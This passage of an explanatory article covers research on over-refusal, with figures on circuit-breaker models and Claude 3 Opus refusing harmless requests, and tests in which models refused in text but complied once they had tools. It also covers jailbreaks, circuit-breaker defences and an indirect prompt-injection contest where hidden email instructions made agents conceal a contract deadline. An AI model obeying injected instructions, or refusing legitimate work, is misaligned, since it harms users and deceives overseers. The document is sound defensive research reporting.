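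Cullen's warning and the 2023 defence do not contradict each other mathematically. A certificate is useful to someone who can explain why a particular ε matters for the task and has a fallback that can cope with an attack. The first condition is hard to meet for photographs, where researchers use 36/255 by convention so that they can compare results. It is easier to meet when the input is a physical measurement with a known error, such as a distance reading.

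The fast check also can't cover every network. Standard attention layers, a main component of language models, have no Lipschitz bound, so an engineer can't simply add a GloRo-style reject score to a network that uses them. Mangal and colleagues suggested in 2023 that attention layers redesigned to have a tight bound might one day provide some security guarantees for language models.

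## From proofs about classifiers to defences for language models

Fredrikson had already helped to attack language models when Mangal and colleagues made that suggestion in October 2023. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which he wrote with Andy Zou, Zifan Wang and Zico Kolter, showed that a program can find text that makes language models, including ChatGPT, answer requests their developers trained them to refuse. Researchers call such an input a jailbreak.

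The position paper treats jailbreaks as adversarial examples and shows one alongside the altered panda and a doctored audio recording. The likeness is looser than the picture suggests, because a jailbreak can add a whole string of gibberish to a request. Mangal and colleagues concede that such strings don't fit directly into a small ball around the original input. Without an agreed radius ε for that ball, it isn't obvious what local robustness means for a chat model.

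They also argue that larger models and more training data will not solve the problem. More data helps a model with inputs that resemble the data, but attackers build adversarial examples to be unlike anything that occurs naturally. The largest models available in 2023 were still vulnerable to them.

### How circuit breakers change a model

The following June, *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024), which Fredrikson co-authored, proposed a defence meant to disrupt the writing of a harmful answer, whatever attack prompted it. Refusal training, by contrast, teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but a model tricked past its refusal can still write the harmful answer. Adversarial training adds known attacks to the training data and often fails against new ones.

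A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each layer, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an internal state. Zou and colleagues train the model so that its internal states on harmful text no longer resemble those of the original model, while its states on harmless text stay the same.

The training objective has a part for each aim. Let h be a state in the original model, which stays frozen, and h′ the matching state in the model under training. The rerouting loss, which applies to harmful examples, is

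max(0, cos(h, h′)),

and the retain loss, which applies to harmless ones, is

‖h − h′‖₂.

The cosine measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. If h is (3, 4) and h′ is (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96 and the penalty is close to its maximum of 1. If h′ is (4, −3), the two are at right angles and the penalty is zero. Turning h′ further, to (−3, −4), lowers the cosine to −1 but not the penalty, which cannot fall below zero. Training starts with all the weight on rerouting and shifts it gradually until the two losses count equally.

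Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20. They trained small added matrices instead of editing the original weights, and the process took 20 minutes on one graphics card. An uncensored language model wrote the harmful examples. For Llama 3, which already refused most harmful requests, they kept only the harmful answers in many of these examples, so that training would cover the model's internal states after a refusal fails. They also added ordinary refusals to the examples of behaviour the model should keep.

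The rerouting loss trains the model only to reach a state unlike the old one. It doesn't specify what the model should write instead, so the model may refuse or produce nonsense. When Zou and colleagues later counted refusals, they included improbable, garbled text as well as the usual phrases of apology.

### Results in 2024 and afterwards

The main tests used two small open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The attack figures below are the share of harmful requests each model complied with. The average covers nine kinds of attack plus the same requests with no attack.

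| Measure | Mistral before | Mistral after | Llama 3 before | Llama 3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack success | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| Most successful attack | 95.0% | 23.3% | 91.2% | 9.6% |
| Knowledge and reasoning score | 65.4 | 65.4 | 68.8 | 68.3 |
| Conversation score, out of 10 | 7.60 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| Harmless requests refused | 2.0% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 6.2% |

Ordinary ability hardly changed, but Llama 3, at least, refused more harmless requests, 31 of 500 (6.2%) compared with 11 before. Zou and colleagues point out that Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model of the time, refused 20.6% of the same requests. Llama 3's rate is modest by comparison, but it is still nearly three times the original.

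Other researchers had adversarially trained a Mistral model against one attack, which succeeded 7.8% of the time against that model and 11.2% of the time against circuit breakers. But another attack succeeded against the adversarially trained model 68.7% of the time, and the average success rate across attacks on it was 31.7%. This was good evidence that circuit breakers generalized better across the attacks of 2024.

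Zou and colleagues also tried the method on a model that could call software functions. When forced to begin its reply with a function call, the model carried out 82% of harmful requests without the method and 14% with it. On a model that accepts images, the success rate of attacks through altered images fell from 91.0% to 14.3%.

Zou and colleagues say explicitly that this last result does not solve the old problem of adversarial images. Their method would not stop an attacker from changing an image classifier's answer, because no class label is harmful in itself. They also limit their claims to single-turn conversations.

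A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) showed that a few simple changes to one of the attacks used in these tests defeated the circuit-breaker models completely. The attack feeds numbers directly into the model instead of text, so few real attackers could use it, and Schwinn accepts that the result may not carry over to ordinary use. But Zou and colleagues had included this kind of attack to represent the worst case, and their figures for it were too optimistic.

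Image classifiers had the same history. Circuit breakers have no equivalent of the GloRo Net's verified accuracy, so there is no proven limit on what a better attack could achieve.

### Gray Swan and testing by attack

Fredrikson did his part of the circuit-breaker work at Gray Swan, where Kolter is chief scientist. He is still an associate professor at Carnegie Mellon, according to CyberScoop's podcast page *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (24 September 2026). Gray Swan raised $40 million in 2026, when Fredrikson said in RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure* (2026) that security had not kept pace with AI.

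Much of the company's evidence comes from its Arena, a website where people compete for prizes by breaking AI models. In October 2026 Fredrikson told Kahn that when the Arena opened in September 2024, skilled contestants could usually jailbreak even the best-defended models within about a day. Developers have since made their models substantially more robust. Over the same period the targets have changed from chatbots to agents, models that can use tools and act for a user. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an early Arena contest that targeted agents and gives an example of an attacker getting a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records.

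Agents are exposed to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent will read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), on which Fredrikson is a senior author, reports on a three-week contest in such attacks. To win, an attack usually had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply. In one scenario, a marketing email told the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

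Some 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which their developers have since replaced. Contestants found at least one working attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, which matters more than the 0.5% average when an attacker can keep trying. Successes also continued at a roughly steady rate as the number of attempts grew.

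Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because contestants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers seldom know that much. But the bound holds only for the attacks people tried, and Dziemian and colleagues note that newer attacks easily beat defences that once had a reported attack success rate of zero.

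The contest also bears on the 2023 claim about scale. Across the models, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant link between scores on a hard science test and resistance to attack (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). More capable Claude models resisted attacks better than less capable ones, but overall a model's family and training seemed to matter more than its ability.

Gray Swan has kept the contest going. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds from late 2025 to August 2026, and Kahn reports that a larger round with $300,000 in prizes opened in October. The company also trains an automated attacker called Shade. In Latent Space's *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, a June 2026 interview, Kolter said Shade now breaks models better than people do. Fredrikson qualified this, saying that Shade finds more breaks in a fixed time on a specific set of tasks, but that he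 didn't think it was superhuman yet.

### What Fredrikson now says about guarantees

In the same interview, Fredrikson compared AI security with ordinary software security, where programmers know how to fix a buffer overflow in a C program by checking the bounds or using a safer language. For AI systems, he said, "we are not there yet." Kolter called provable protection against prompt injection a good goal but, like bug-free software, one the field probably won't reach soon.

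Fredrikson still sees a use for proofs about code. His earlier research was on code that an algorithm can check for security, and he told Latent Space that such code can give very high assurance for almost any policy. It can take 10 or 20 times as long to write as ordinary code, but he now thinks coding agents could do that work. This would give a useful guarantee about the program an agent writes, but the agent itself would be as easy to hijack as before.

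He also still works on certified image classifiers. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built one with more than a billion parameters, where most earlier systems of this type had at most 32 million. They avoided attention because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control, an obstacle that Mangal and colleagues described in 2023 and that remained in January 2026. Their network instead mixes information between parts of an image by shifting some of the values sideways, which leaves distances unchanged.

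Fredrikson recommends that a filter stop an agent when the action it plans would break a policy. If an agent comes across a prompt injection, he said, its owner may want to know, but won't necessarily want the agent to stop after three hours of work. Gray Swan sells a filter model, Cygnal, that sits between the user, the language model and its tools. He and his co-authors on the contest paper also call for defences in the surrounding system, including designs that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from steering it.

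A model's text responses also don't reliably predict its actions. CyberScoop's summary of Fredrikson's September interview mentions tests in which models refused harmful requests in text but complied once they had tools.

### Circuit breakers beside the earlier safeguards

The circuit-breaker paper cites neither the self-correction paper nor the degradation paper, so a direct comparison is an inference. However, Mangal draws a broader connection in his research statement. He describes run-time mechanisms that abstain based on a network's input, output and internal state, and proposes extending his work on them from image classifiers to language models.

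| | Self-correcting network | Rejecting network | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a violation | Scores in an order that a written rule forbids | No proof of local robustness at this input | Internal states like those the original model had on harmful examples |
| Where it acts | On the finished scores | On the finished answer | Inside the network, through training |
| What happens when it fires | New order of scores, same values | No class | Refusal or garbled text |
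| Support | Proof for every input where the rules are consistent | Proof that accepted answers are stable within ε | Measured success rates of chosen attacks |

Circuit breakers use training to change how the model computes, and the effect appears whenever the model's internal states move towards harmful ones. No separate check runs, so "fires" is a loose word for what they do. In this respect the method is closer to weight repair than to a run-time check, and like repair, it can also spoil good answers.

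Zou and colleagues also tested a defence closer to the rejecting network. They trained a probe, a small second classifier, to read the model's internal states after each token and replace the answer with a refusal if it detected harm. Over five tests, the better version of the probe cut average attack success on Mistral from 80.6% to 14.3%, compared with 11.2% for circuit breakers. The attackers in those tests didn't know about the probe or try to fool it, so the result probably overstates its effectiveness. An engineer could combine the probe with circuit breakers, as the paper suggests.

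### Why ordering rules do not carry over directly

A language model ranks classes in the sense that it scores every token in its vocabulary at each step. An engineer could in principle attach a self-correcting layer that keeps a certain token from ranking first. That would ban a word, but it would not ban instructions for making a weapon, because someone can write those in many different words, each of which is harmless in other sentences.

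The rule would have to cover the whole answer. Even a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows 10⁴⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, so no layer could score and rank them all. A program could check one answer at a time if it could decide whether that answer was harmful, but nobody has a definition of harmful text that would let a program settle every case. Zou and colleagues used a trained classifier to judge their results, then checked its judgments by hand.

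Mangal and colleagues had faced this difficulty with images. They ruled out using a second network to judge similarity because an attacker could fool that network too. Applying their argument to harmful text is an inference, but a fairly safe one. If a self-correcting layer's precondition were "the request is harmful", its guarantee would be only as reliable as whatever judged the request.

Rules are more promising for an agent's actions. A program can check whether a payment exceeds a limit or an email is going outside the company, and block the action if so. This resembles a safe-ordering constraint, and Mangal observes that specifications are easier to find for whole systems than for the networks inside them. But such a rule would not have protected the contract deadline in the contest. Marking an email as read is normal for an email agent, and it was harmful there only because of what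 the email said. Kolter makes the related point that businesses' policies are often too vague to write as hard limits. Cygnal is for those policies, but it is itself a trained model, so its reliability again has to be measured by attacking it.

### Wrongful refusal and degradation

When Llama 3 with circuit breakers refuses a harmless request, the user loses an answer the model could have given. A degradation attack causes the same loss for the user of a certified classifier. In both cases the safeguard causes the loss, and a test that counts only harmful or incorrect answers would not detect it.

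The 31 refusals in 500 came from ordinary requests, not attacks. They correspond to the correct answers that a GloRo Net withholds on unaltered images. In a degradation attack on a language model, someone would have to provoke the refusal on purpose. Fredrikson's example of the agent stopped after three hours shows how that could happen. If a filter halts an agent whenever it detects a prompt injection, anyone who can plant one on a web page can end the agent's work without hijacking it. Fredrikson's reason for letting the agent continue was usefulness. The parallel with degradation attacks is an inference, but it supports the same advice.

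The argument that degradation attacks work even against a perfect certifier does not carry over to language models. There is no comparable theorem that a language model must refuse some harmless requests, so better training might keep reducing how many it refuses. It is also harder to judge whether a refusal is wrong, because people can disagree about whether a question on poisons deserves an answer, while a labelled photograph has a correct class.

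A certified classifier has to reject some inputs so that every answer it does give comes with a proof. With circuit breakers, models also refused more often, and the attacks tested in 2024 succeeded less often, but there is no proof that an answer that gets through is harmless.
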